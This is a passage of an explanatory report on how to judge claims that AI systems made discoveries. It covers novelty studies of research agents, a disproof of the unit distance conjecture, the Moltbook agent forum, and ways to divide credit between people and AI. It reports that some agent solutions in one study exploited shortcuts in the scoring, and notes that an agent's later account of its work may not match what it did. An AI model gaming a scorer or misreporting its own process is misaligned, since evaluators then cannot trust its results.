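The paper's main example is about how flexible each part of a protein is. A model based on local contacts may work for compact proteins but fail for ones that bend at a hinge. Adjusting the model's coefficients would only be search. The system instead added a new type of interaction, in which local flexibility depends on slow movements of the whole chain. The test was minimum description length, which accepts a more complicated model only if the added complexity shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

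Wang and Buehler's definition of discovery is precise, but it depends on the schema. A system that starts with a small vocabulary can "discover" things that are already in textbooks. So when a change meets the definition, someone still has to search the literature to find out whether it is new to the world.

### How often agents produce new methods and ideas

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of new methods. The researchers gave seven frontier models 36 research and development tasks, such as improving a machine-learning model or making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor solution, an automatic scorer and a time limit of between two and twelve hours. Every model tried every task three times, and the researchers examined each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all.

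Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories, and people reviewed every one it labelled novel. Only three (1.2 per cent) kept the label. The largest group, 111 solutions (44 per cent), added several known techniques to a standard approach. Another 16 (6.3 per cent) exploited shortcuts in the scoring, about five times as many as were novel.

None of the three novel solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models with the highest best scores. One came from Kimi K2.7, which had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the parts accordingly and corrected the remaining errors. Motion estimation and error correction were existing techniques, but using them this way was not an obvious step from the standard approaches to the task.

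The figure of 1.2 per cent could be too low. People checked the solutions that Claude called novel, but they didn't check the others for novelty Claude had missed. The tasks also rewarded high scores, and combining known techniques is a sensible way to get them. Most importantly, the results weren't compared with human work. A human engineer with twelve hours and a slow program would probably also try the standard tricks first.

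*When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares agents with people, but more on performance than on originality. Methods designed by agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 configurations. Eight of those ten were on a single task, labelling the emotions in short texts.

The largest comparison of research ideas, as opposed to finished methods, is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026). Tang and Yang gave agents groups of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 fields. The instructions required novelty, and one agent's prompt asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The researchers then converted each idea and each human paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could calculate how far apart any two were.

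The agents' ideas were closer together than human papers in the same area, with an average distance of 0.554 against 0.599. They were also closer to the five starting papers, at 0.322 against 0.410 for human papers that later cited those five. The small size of four of the five language models doesn't seem to explain this, because the ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, were the closest to the starting papers.

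This is good evidence that the agents' ideas covered a narrower range, but distance isn't the same as novelty. An idea can be far from five papers on batteries just because it is about another subject, and a one-line change to a known method can be new and important. The human papers had also gone through months of work and peer review, while each agent's idea was only a proposal.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas derived from their own papers. For each paper, 26 language models received the background and the central puzzle, but not the paper's hypothesis, and proposed their own hypotheses. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and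 willingness to adopt the idea.

Older chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses, while models that reason before answering proposed more varied ones. Scientists rarely propose that an effect doesn't exist, and all of the models were even less likely to do so. The ratings are biased, however, because scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel.

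The same survey casts doubt on research that uses AI to judge novelty. No AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, and automatic methods did little better than chance at picking the more novel of two ideas. Human experts aren't very consistent either. In a separate set of conference reviews, one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's only 61 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to judge how novel a result is separately from whether an earlier answer exists, which a single citation can settle.

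The newest of these studies, *rTaste* (2026), is more favourable to agents. It had agents read a paper and propose an experiment inspired by it. Reviewers judged 194 of the proposals to be sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the paper and were non-obvious. A proposal counted as non-obvious if at least two reviewers thought that few or none of ten researchers would have listed it. But the agents' ideas also converged. For one paper on faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of the paper's correctness argument in all eight test conditions.

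### The unit distance conjecture

The strongest case for a new idea from an AI system is a result that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A cleverer use of the grid gives more pairs. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two different ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². From any point well inside a large grid, moving 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up, therefore leads to a point at distance √65. There are 16 such moves, including swaps and reflections. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, these distances become 1, and there are nearly 8n pairs at that distance (16n divided by two, since each pair has two ends).

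A number that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways gives more pairs. Erdős used this to reach about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its unreleased models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs that are exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is small, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. But any fixed δ above zero disproves the conjecture, which says that δ must shrink to zero as n grows.

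To see the key step, it helps to know why 65 works. In the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, the primes 5 and 13 both split:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both points are the same distance from zero, and using more primes that split gives more such points. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce far more differences of length 1. It then used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to prove that suitable systems exist.

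Number theorists already knew these tools. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) cites Golod and Shafarevich's paper from 1964. But nobody had successfully applied the tools to this problem. So if we check each claim in the result separately, only the connection and the theorem are new.

A hidden earlier solution is much less plausible here than for Problem 333. Noga Alon of Princeton, who heard Erdős lecture on the problem, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Most of them expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that repeated the consensus in its training data would have given the wrong answer.

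Alon and eight other mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, with their reflections, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Arul Shankar wrote that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Daniel Litt called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, was more restrained. He asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry and answered with "a moderated yes".

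OpenAI had given these mathematicians early access and chose which of their remarks to put in its announcement, so the quotations may be a favourable selection. Other people's use of the idea is better evidence. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). The conjecture, also due to Erdős, is roughly that when you add and multiply the members of a set of numbers in pairs, at least one of the two operations must produce many different results. It remains open for whole numbers.

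In Boden's terms, the proof is most naturally combinational, because it joins two familiar areas of mathematics in an unfamiliar way. In Wang and Buehler's terms, the answer depends on the schema. If the schema is the usual tools of discrete geometry, the model made a discovery, because it brought in new types of object, but if it is all published mathematics, the model carried out a very good search. People who disagree about whether the model "really discovered" anything may just be assuming different schemas.

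### Models trained only up to a date

Another way to rule out a copied answer is to train a model only on texts written before some date and ask it to make a discovery that people made later. In the best-known proposal, Hassabis's Einstein test, the cutoff is 1901 and the target is special relativity.

A cheaper version takes an existing model and compares its ideas with research published after its training ended. Liu and colleagues did this while building their test of novelty checks. They chose 30 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ended in January 2026, generate 100 ideas from each. Another Claude model then compared every idea with the most similar papers from before and after March 2026. For 407 of the 3,000 ideas (about 14 per cent), it judged that later papers established at least one of the idea's contributions and that none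 of the earlier papers it checked had established any.

The 14 per cent figure probably overstates the model's foresight. The second model looked at only the eight most similar earlier papers, so it could have missed an older source. A paper that appears in April has usually been in progress for months, so some of the researchers probably had the idea before Claude did. If you make a hundred suggestions for extending a popular paper, some are likely to match what people do next. To know how good 14 per cent is, we'd need to compare it with the result for a hundred suggestions per paper from human researchers.

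Tang and Yang did compare their agents with humans. They let the agents retrieve only papers available when the starting papers came out, then checked how many of the following year's most common research keywords appeared in the agents' ideas. The agents covered 28.5 per cent, against 36.5 per cent for human papers that cited the starting papers. The language models may still have learned from later papers during training, but that should have helped the agents, which makes their lower score more telling. However, the measure favours ideas that became popular, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

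A full Einstein test would be hard to interpret whether the model passed or failed. Far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models train on, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak. We would learn little about whether a stronger model could have made the discovery.

If the model succeeds, the answer could have leaked through a later edition with the wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book. The testers could also have given it away in the prompt, because they know which of the many puzzles of 1901 turned out to matter. Some of relativity was already in print. Henri Poincaré questioned in 1898 whether two distant events can be simultaneous in any absolute sense, so a model that raised the same doubt might be repeating him. If the model produced a thousand theories and the testers picked out the one that looked like Einstein's, they would deserve much of the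 credit for recognising it.

The testers could fix some of these problems by writing the prompts without knowing the answer, limiting the number of attempts and having the model rank its own theories before anyone compares them with history. They could also include false leads that physicists of the time took seriously. If the model ranked relativity first under those conditions, the result would be hard to dismiss.

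### Whether recombination counts

A common reply to the studies of agents' methods is that most human invention is also recombination. Even critics of autonomous AI science accept part of this. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that Claude Shannon founded information theory by combining probability theory with electrical engineering. They think language models can make connections of that kind.

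The reply works against the claim that a result can't be new because its parts are old, and the unit distance proof is a clear counterexample to that claim. But the reply gives little support to the novelty of the 111 stacked solutions in Li and colleagues' study, which depends on whether a competent person would have tried the same combination. Patent law similarly requires an invention to be more than an obvious step for someone with ordinary skill in the field. A team could apply *rTaste*'s version of that standard to any result by asking ten researchers, before they see the result, what they would try.

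Bisht and colleagues think the harder case is an idea that contradicts what researchers in the field believe. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. His colleagues were hostile for years, but he eventually won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues expect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have discarded the observation as an error.

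The unit distance proof also contradicted what most experts believed, but Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument. This seems right, because a proof can overturn a consensus as soon as someone checks it. Shechtman's pattern could have been a flaw in the sample, and ruling that out took more experiments and a willingness to doubt the textbook. If an AI system stood by an anomaly like his until experiments confirmed it, that would be better evidence on this point than another theorem.

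## Check whether the agents acted without human direction: Moltbook

When a result seems to come from an AI system, a person may have made the important decisions behind it. This is hard to check from outside, as it was with Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, invented a private language and written manifestos against humanity. Musk took these as early signs of the singularity.

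Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that reads text files on the owner's computer. One file describes the agent's personality, another stores its memories, and a third lists what to do at each "heartbeat", when a timer wakes the agent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent joined Moltbook by installing instructions that added the site to this list. Each time it checked the site, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

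Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that researchers at the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and that only about 17,000 human accounts operated all those agents. Far fewer agents posted. The 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March came from about 121,000 authors.

### How a person can be behind a post

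People could influence what appeared on Moltbook in at least four ways.

- They could write instructions that applied to every visit. Moltbook's own file suggested topics, such as something the agent had "helped your human with today". One checklist, quoted in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), tells the agent to fetch the newest 25 posts, find three that interest it and comment.
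- They could write the personality file. An owner who writes "you are a prophet" has chosen the subject of many future posts without touching any of them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares such an agent to "a programmable persona".
- They could give a direct order. An agent called S1nth posted that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone, an example from Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*.
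- They could post as the agent. Anyone with an agent's access key could send text to the site without using a language model at all, and while the database was exposed, anyone could get a key.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

### The timing test

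Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour by looking at when the agents posted. The data covered the site's first fortnight and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts. Moltbook initially told agents to check the site at intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent on this schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can give orders at any time. The measure ignores comments, because a scheduled agent can reply as soon as someone mentions it.

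Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. It is zero for an agent that posts like clockwork. Here are two invented accounts with the same average gap:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 08:00, 12:00, 16:30, 20:00, 00:00 | 08:00, 09:00, 10:00, 11:00, 00:00 |
| Gaps in hours | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 13 |
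| Average gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.41 | 6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.10 | 1.5 |

For account B, the gaps differ from the average of 4 by −3, −3, −3 and 9. The squares of these differences add up to 108. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of gaps) gives 36. The square root of 36 is 6, and 6 divided by the average gap is 1.5.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. Only 9,838 accounts, 18 per cent of the total, had the five posts the method required. Of these, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and 29.9 per cent ambiguous.

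These percentages depend heavily on the details of the method. A version of Li's paper from five days earlier, which required only three posts and covered a shorter period, classed 26.5 per cent of accounts as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. In that version, irregular accounts were also more likely to have throwaway owner accounts and promotional content, which would support the timing measure. In the later version, neither ownership nor content was significantly associated with timing.

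### What timing can't show

Regular timing suggests that a schedule triggered the posts, but it doesn't show who chose their content. Account A's owner could have written "preach Crustafarianism every time you wake up" in its personality file.

Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote the posts either. Account B could be an agent that posts every hour, on a laptop that its owner closed just after 11:00 and reopened shortly before midnight. Lewis lists several other possible causes, including limits on how often the site accepts requests and owners who run out of paid model use.

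Li's threshold for autonomy, a coefficient of variation below 0.5, is also strict, because agents could choose not to post when they woke up. Suppose an agent wakes at regular intervals and posts at a randomly chosen fraction p of its check-ins. Over a long period its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), so it has to post at more than three-quarters of its check-ins to score below 0.5. An agent that posts at half of them scores about 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, even if no human ever directs it.

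The schedule changed during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old copies of Moltbook's instructions, which show that the site shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted every four hours for six days and then every half hour for five would score about 1.2. Li's method would class that agent as human-influenced, even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

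The site's busiest commenters show that a fully automated account can still be under human direction. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments that Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, although their comments were more varied than this would suggest. Whoever ran them had presumably decided to flood the site and left the commenting to the software.

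### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced six themes that had attracted attention: consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion, hostility to humans, secret languages and the phrase "my human". For each theme, Li searched for keywords and identified the account behind the earliest match. The accounts behind the first three posted at irregular intervals. The account behind the hostility theme scored 0.88, which is ambiguous, and the last two couldn't be classified. None of the six themes came from a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that people were overwhelmingly responsible for the viral stories.

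This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 15.3 per cent of the classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴).

Keywords are also an unreliable way to find where an idea began. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Language models produce this kind of text easily, though Li thought it read like careful human writing. Its author was probably Dominus, an account Lewis also studied, which was posting about error correction at the time. That night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one, so software was posting at least some of its text.

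All six themes also made up a smaller share of posts after the service was interrupted in early February, which Li took as a sign that they had depended on human effort. Hostile posts fell most, from 0.43 per cent to 0.06 per cent. But "my human" also fell almost fourfold, even though Li attributes that phrase to the site's own suggestions. A theme's share can also fall because people or agents post more about other things, and promotional posts did increase after the interruption.

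### What the interruption revealed

Li's main evidence that the timing measure works comes from the same interruption. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and when it returned on 3 February, every agent's access key had stopped working, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li infers that people were closely involved in running these accounts.

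This was a clever test, but an attentive owner might reconnect an agent within an hour without telling it what to post. The comparison also seems out of date, since 36.9 per cent is close to the irregular share in Li's earlier version, while the later version puts it at 54.8 per cent. And Li elsewhere gives the opposite account of who came back first. The share of active accounts that looked autonomous rose from 9.2 per cent before the interruption to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February, which Li attributes to scheduled agents resuming before people did.

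It isn't clear how long the site was offline. Li says 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a burst of activity between those times, on 2 February. An outage of either length would distort the timing measure. An agent that posted every four hours for the rest of the fortnight would score just over 1 with a 44-hour gap and about 1.6 with a 68-hour gap. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than a second, so Li may have counted many such agents as human-influenced.

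Li did the study in under three weeks and warned that errors might remain. The study gives good reasons to doubt that the agents acted alone, but it doesn't establish that people wrote the viral posts.

### Later studies

The strongest evidence against the timing measure comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who examined the 100 most active accounts still posting in March. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, which they defined as a score of 0.7 or more. Yet these accounts were obviously automated. The busiest carried out 58,995 actions, a median of 0.012 seconds apart. The results aren't directly comparable with Li's, because they include comments, and the busiest accounts may not be typical. But they show that software can produce very irregular timing without a person at the keyboard.

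Another finding by the same researchers supports Li's broader suspicion. Agents' behaviour changed quickly when the site's operators changed the rules. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell by 88 per cent. After it banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main forum, daily posts about cryptocurrency there fell by 83 per cent. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the operators made it a step in the checklist.

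Owners' influence is harder to measure. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents resembled their owners in their posts even when the agents' public profiles were empty, so an outsider can't rule out human influence by reading a profile. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no overlap between how owners and agents described themselves, but these short descriptions leave out most of what an owner might have written in the private files.

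Some researchers are more willing to credit the agents. *Agents in the Wild* reports that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. But a religion could appear just as quickly if a few owners told their agents to start one. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious, and says its researchers never checked whether every account was non-human.

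Lewis describes a better candidate for something the agents developed among themselves. AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, commented that *isnad* was an early form of error correction. *Isnad* is the chain of narrators that scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. An agent called eudaemon_0 adopted AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours, and applied *isnad* to deciding which software add-ons an agent could trust. Other accounts later used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. eudaemon_0 was certainly automated, since it once posted two comments of over 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart.

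But the household's agent had Islamic traditions and prayer reminders built into its instructions, and eudaemon_0's regular job was to build a security tool for its owner. So people had supplied both subjects that the agents connected. The agents may have connected them on their own, but we'd need to see their instructions to be sure. Such mutual influence also seems to have been unusual. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes a study of about 290,000 posts that found no social dynamics like those of human communities.

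### Which logs to demand

Anyone who claims that an agent did something without human direction should be able to produce these records:

1. Every instruction, personality and memory file as it was at the time, with a history of who changed it. This includes instructions that the agent downloaded from a website.
2. What started each run: a timer, a mention by another account or a message from the owner.
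3. All of the owner's messages to the agent since its creation. An order from last week may still be in its memory.
4. The model's complete inputs and outputs, including its use of tools.
5. The website's record of when each post arrived and which key sent it. If a post doesn't match any output from the model, a person or another program wrote it.

An owner can edit files on their own computer, so copies held by the website and the company that runs the model are more trustworthy.

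With these records, an investigator can trace the idea in a post back to where it first appeared. If the owner's message says "start a religion about crabs", the agent may deserve credit for the wording but not the idea. If the owner only said "go and post", as S1nth's apparently did, a person triggered the post but the agent chose its subject. The investigator can also give fresh copies of the agent the same files and feed, remove a suspicious instruction for half of them, and compare how often each group produces the idea.

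Without logs, we don't know how much direction an agent had. The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that 63 seats for prophets were still available. A person or a language model could have written that as a joke. Without the logs, the post shouldn't count as evidence that an agent invented the religion, or that agents can't invent one. AI companies have less of an excuse for missing logs than Moltbook's users, because they can record everything their agents do. If a company announces an autonomous discovery but won't let independent reviewers see the logs, its claim of autonomy remains unproven even if the discovery is correct.

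## Divide the credit between people and machine

Even with complete logs, the question "Did the AI discover it?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. A person might choose the problem, the system might find the method, and a second person might realise that one of the system's forty outputs matters. It helps to divide the discovery into decisions and ask who made each one.

| Decision | What to ask | Record needed | Person, system, both or unknown? |
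|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who picked it, and from what list? | The first prompt and any earlier drafts of it | |
| Framing it | Who decided what would count as an answer, and which hints to include? | Standing instructions, attached files and examples | |
| Supplying the method | Where did the key idea first appear? | Full transcripts, and every paper or dataset the system opened | |
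| Steering | Who decided to continue, stop or change direction? | All later messages with their times, and the failed branches | |
| Selecting among outputs | Who picked this result, and out of how many? | The discarded outputs and any rankings | |
| Verifying | Who chose the checks, and who carried them out? | Test code, proof files, laboratory notes and reviewers' comments | |
| Interpreting | Who worked out what the result means? | Drafts of the paper and the announcement | |

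Failed attempts are easy to overlook. Suppose a physicist tells a system to drop three bad ideas, and the fourth one works. If the team publishes only the transcript for the fourth, the system will seem to have found the right idea by itself.

Mo (2026) proposes in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that research tools keep such records automatically, along with the model's version and settings. Mo also warns that an agent's later explanation of its work may not match how it reached the result, so a transcript is better evidence than a summary the agent writes afterwards. Under Mo's proposal, each paper would also name the person responsible for checking each AI contribution. This responsibility is separate from credit, because a person can be responsible for checking a proof without having had any of the ideas in it.

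The rows don't count equally. Anyone can pick a famous conjecture from a list, so OpenAI's staff deserve little credit for the unit distance proof if all they did was choose the problem. But for a biologist with billions of genes to search, deciding where to look may be most of the work.

### Scales and labels

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler scheme in early 2026, along with their mathematics system Aletheia. They give each result a letter for autonomy and a number for significance. H means people did most of the work, C means people and AI collaborated, and A means the AI worked essentially alone. The numbers run from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough, with publishable research at 2.

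Rating the AI's contribution separately from the result's importance distinguishes results that a headline could describe the same way, as "AI helps crack maths problem". If an AI solves an easy problem alone, the result might be A1. If a mathematician proves a landmark theorem and uses AI only to search the literature, it would be H4. But a single letter can't show who made each of the seven decisions. Two results could both reasonably get a C even if one mathematician supplied the key lemma and the other picked the only correct proof out of 200.

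*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) classifies systems by what they can do. An AI scientific assistant works under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out research on a computer, while a self-driving laboratory chooses and runs physical experiments within a set domain. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise their theories. What a system can do may differ from what it did in a particular project. For example, the user may have supplied the hypothesis even though the system can form its own.

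The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt divided the credit much more finely in a paper on an algebraic geometry problem that he says GPT-5 solved without human help. He labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced the proofs, Claude wrote some of the text, and Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.2 produced the Lean versions.

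Labelling paragraphs takes a lot of time, and The Decoder points out that the labels don't show who wrote the prompt or selected the output. They also record who wrote the words, which can differ from who had the idea. If Schmitt had explained GPT-5's proof in his own words, the paragraph would have been labelled human. The links in his experiment are more valuable than the labels because readers can use them to trace an idea to its source.

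### The zeros of the zeta function

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. A zero is an input for which the function equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and Claude raised that proven minimum to 67.2 per cent.

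Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of programs. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

Anthropic's account is detailed enough to fill in most of the table:

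| Decision | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis | Found a result on a related question |
| Framing it | Sumner left the mathematical choices open | Made those choices |
| Supplying the method | Earlier mathematicians published the main ingredients | Combined them |
| Steering | Sumner asked for a second attempt and sent encouragement | Directed the subagents |
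| Selecting among outputs | Anthropic decided to announce the result | Rejected failed ideas and offered to write up this one |
| Verifying | Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper | Searched for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and helped write a Lean version |
| Interpreting | The Anthropic mathematicians wrote a shorter note for experts | Wrote the paper and an account of how it reached the result |

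Credit for the method is the hardest to judge. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they depended on the hypothesis being true. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use them without that assumption. Claude combined this work with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. The new step was an inequality that uses two totals to give a minimum number of zeros on the line.

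In a toy version, suppose each zero on the line contributes a positive number and each zero off the line a negative one. We know only that the numbers add up to 6 and their squares add up to 18. Whenever the sum is positive, the count of positive numbers must be at least the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares. Here that is 36/18, so we can prove from the two totals that at least two zeros are on the line, without locating any of them. There may be more than two. For example, if the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and −1, three zeros are on the line.

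According to Anthropic, treating the positive and negative parts together made the difference. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said the problem "was in need of a new real idea" and that Claude's result seems to provide one. So Claude deserves most of the credit for the combination, and the earlier mathematicians deserve it for what Claude combined.

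Sumner's part is harder to classify. His messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself" and contained no mathematics, so a short program that sent the same words at intervals might have worked as well. But after 650 failures, Sumner decided that Claude should continue, and there would have been no result if he had given up. The steering row should credit him with persistence and Claude with the mathematical choices.

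Some human expertise doesn't appear in any message, and the first place to look for it is the training. Claude learned from mathematicians' published work, but so does every number theorist, and one who has read Montgomery still gets credit for her own theorems. Specialists would deserve some of the credit if they had spent months training the model on problems very close to this one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe how the company trained this version of Claude.

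The scaffold was Claude Code, and its engineers' work made the long search possible. Because other people can use Claude Code on problems that its engineers never considered, the engineers deserve credit more for building a general tool than for what this search found.

Expertise was most visible in the checking. Claude's subagents compared their work with zeros that people had already calculated, and downloaded 54 papers to look for an earlier version of the result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Levent Alpöge, who would announce the Riemann proof in November, did so with Ralph Furman. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston then examined the paper as outside experts. If they only confirmed the argument, they increased confidence in the theorem but did not contribute to the idea. Claude revised the paper in mid-August to make the proof clearer and add historical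 context. Comparing the two versions would show whether the mathematics changed as well.

### The enzyme claim

Anthropic made a similar claim about biology on 23 September, when *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and nobody knows what it does. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it and a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

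Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that biologists already knew the enzyme. Anthropic's claim is about the partner gene and the repeats. About 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. From these they selected about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20.

According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, people prompted the agents to look for unknown partner genes next to the enzymes but didn't mention repeats. One agent sent another to inspect the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent opened it as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and called the stretch "spectacular" because it could see a row of repeats just by reading it. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps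 between them and searched the literature. If this account is complete, the agents noticed the repeats without being asked, while looking for the partner genes that people had asked them to find.

| Decision | Anthropic's account | What an outsider would still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Scientists chose reverse transcriptases as a test case | How much they already knew about this group |
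| Framing it | Scientists asked for unknown partner genes and supplied five example enzymes | The exact prompt, and why they chose those five |
| Supplying the method | Agents wrote their own search software, and one read the raw DNA | Why an agent looked at that stretch |
| Steering | Nobody intervened after the first prompt | Whether the complete logs confirm this |
| Selecting among outputs | Agents narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20 | How people chose ART from the 20 |
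| Verifying | Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments | Whether the enzyme is active |
| Interpreting | An agent noticed the similarity to CRISPR, and Anthropic's chief executive suggested that ART might edit genes | What ART does |

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports his account in detail. Mestre found the enzymes in 2022, and a company he briefly advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages they come from.

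Mestre says the group had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had also analysed data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers, the same data that Anthropic says its AI retrieved independently. The group hadn't published these findings, but it had shared them with Claude. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about jumbotrons. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about the systems.

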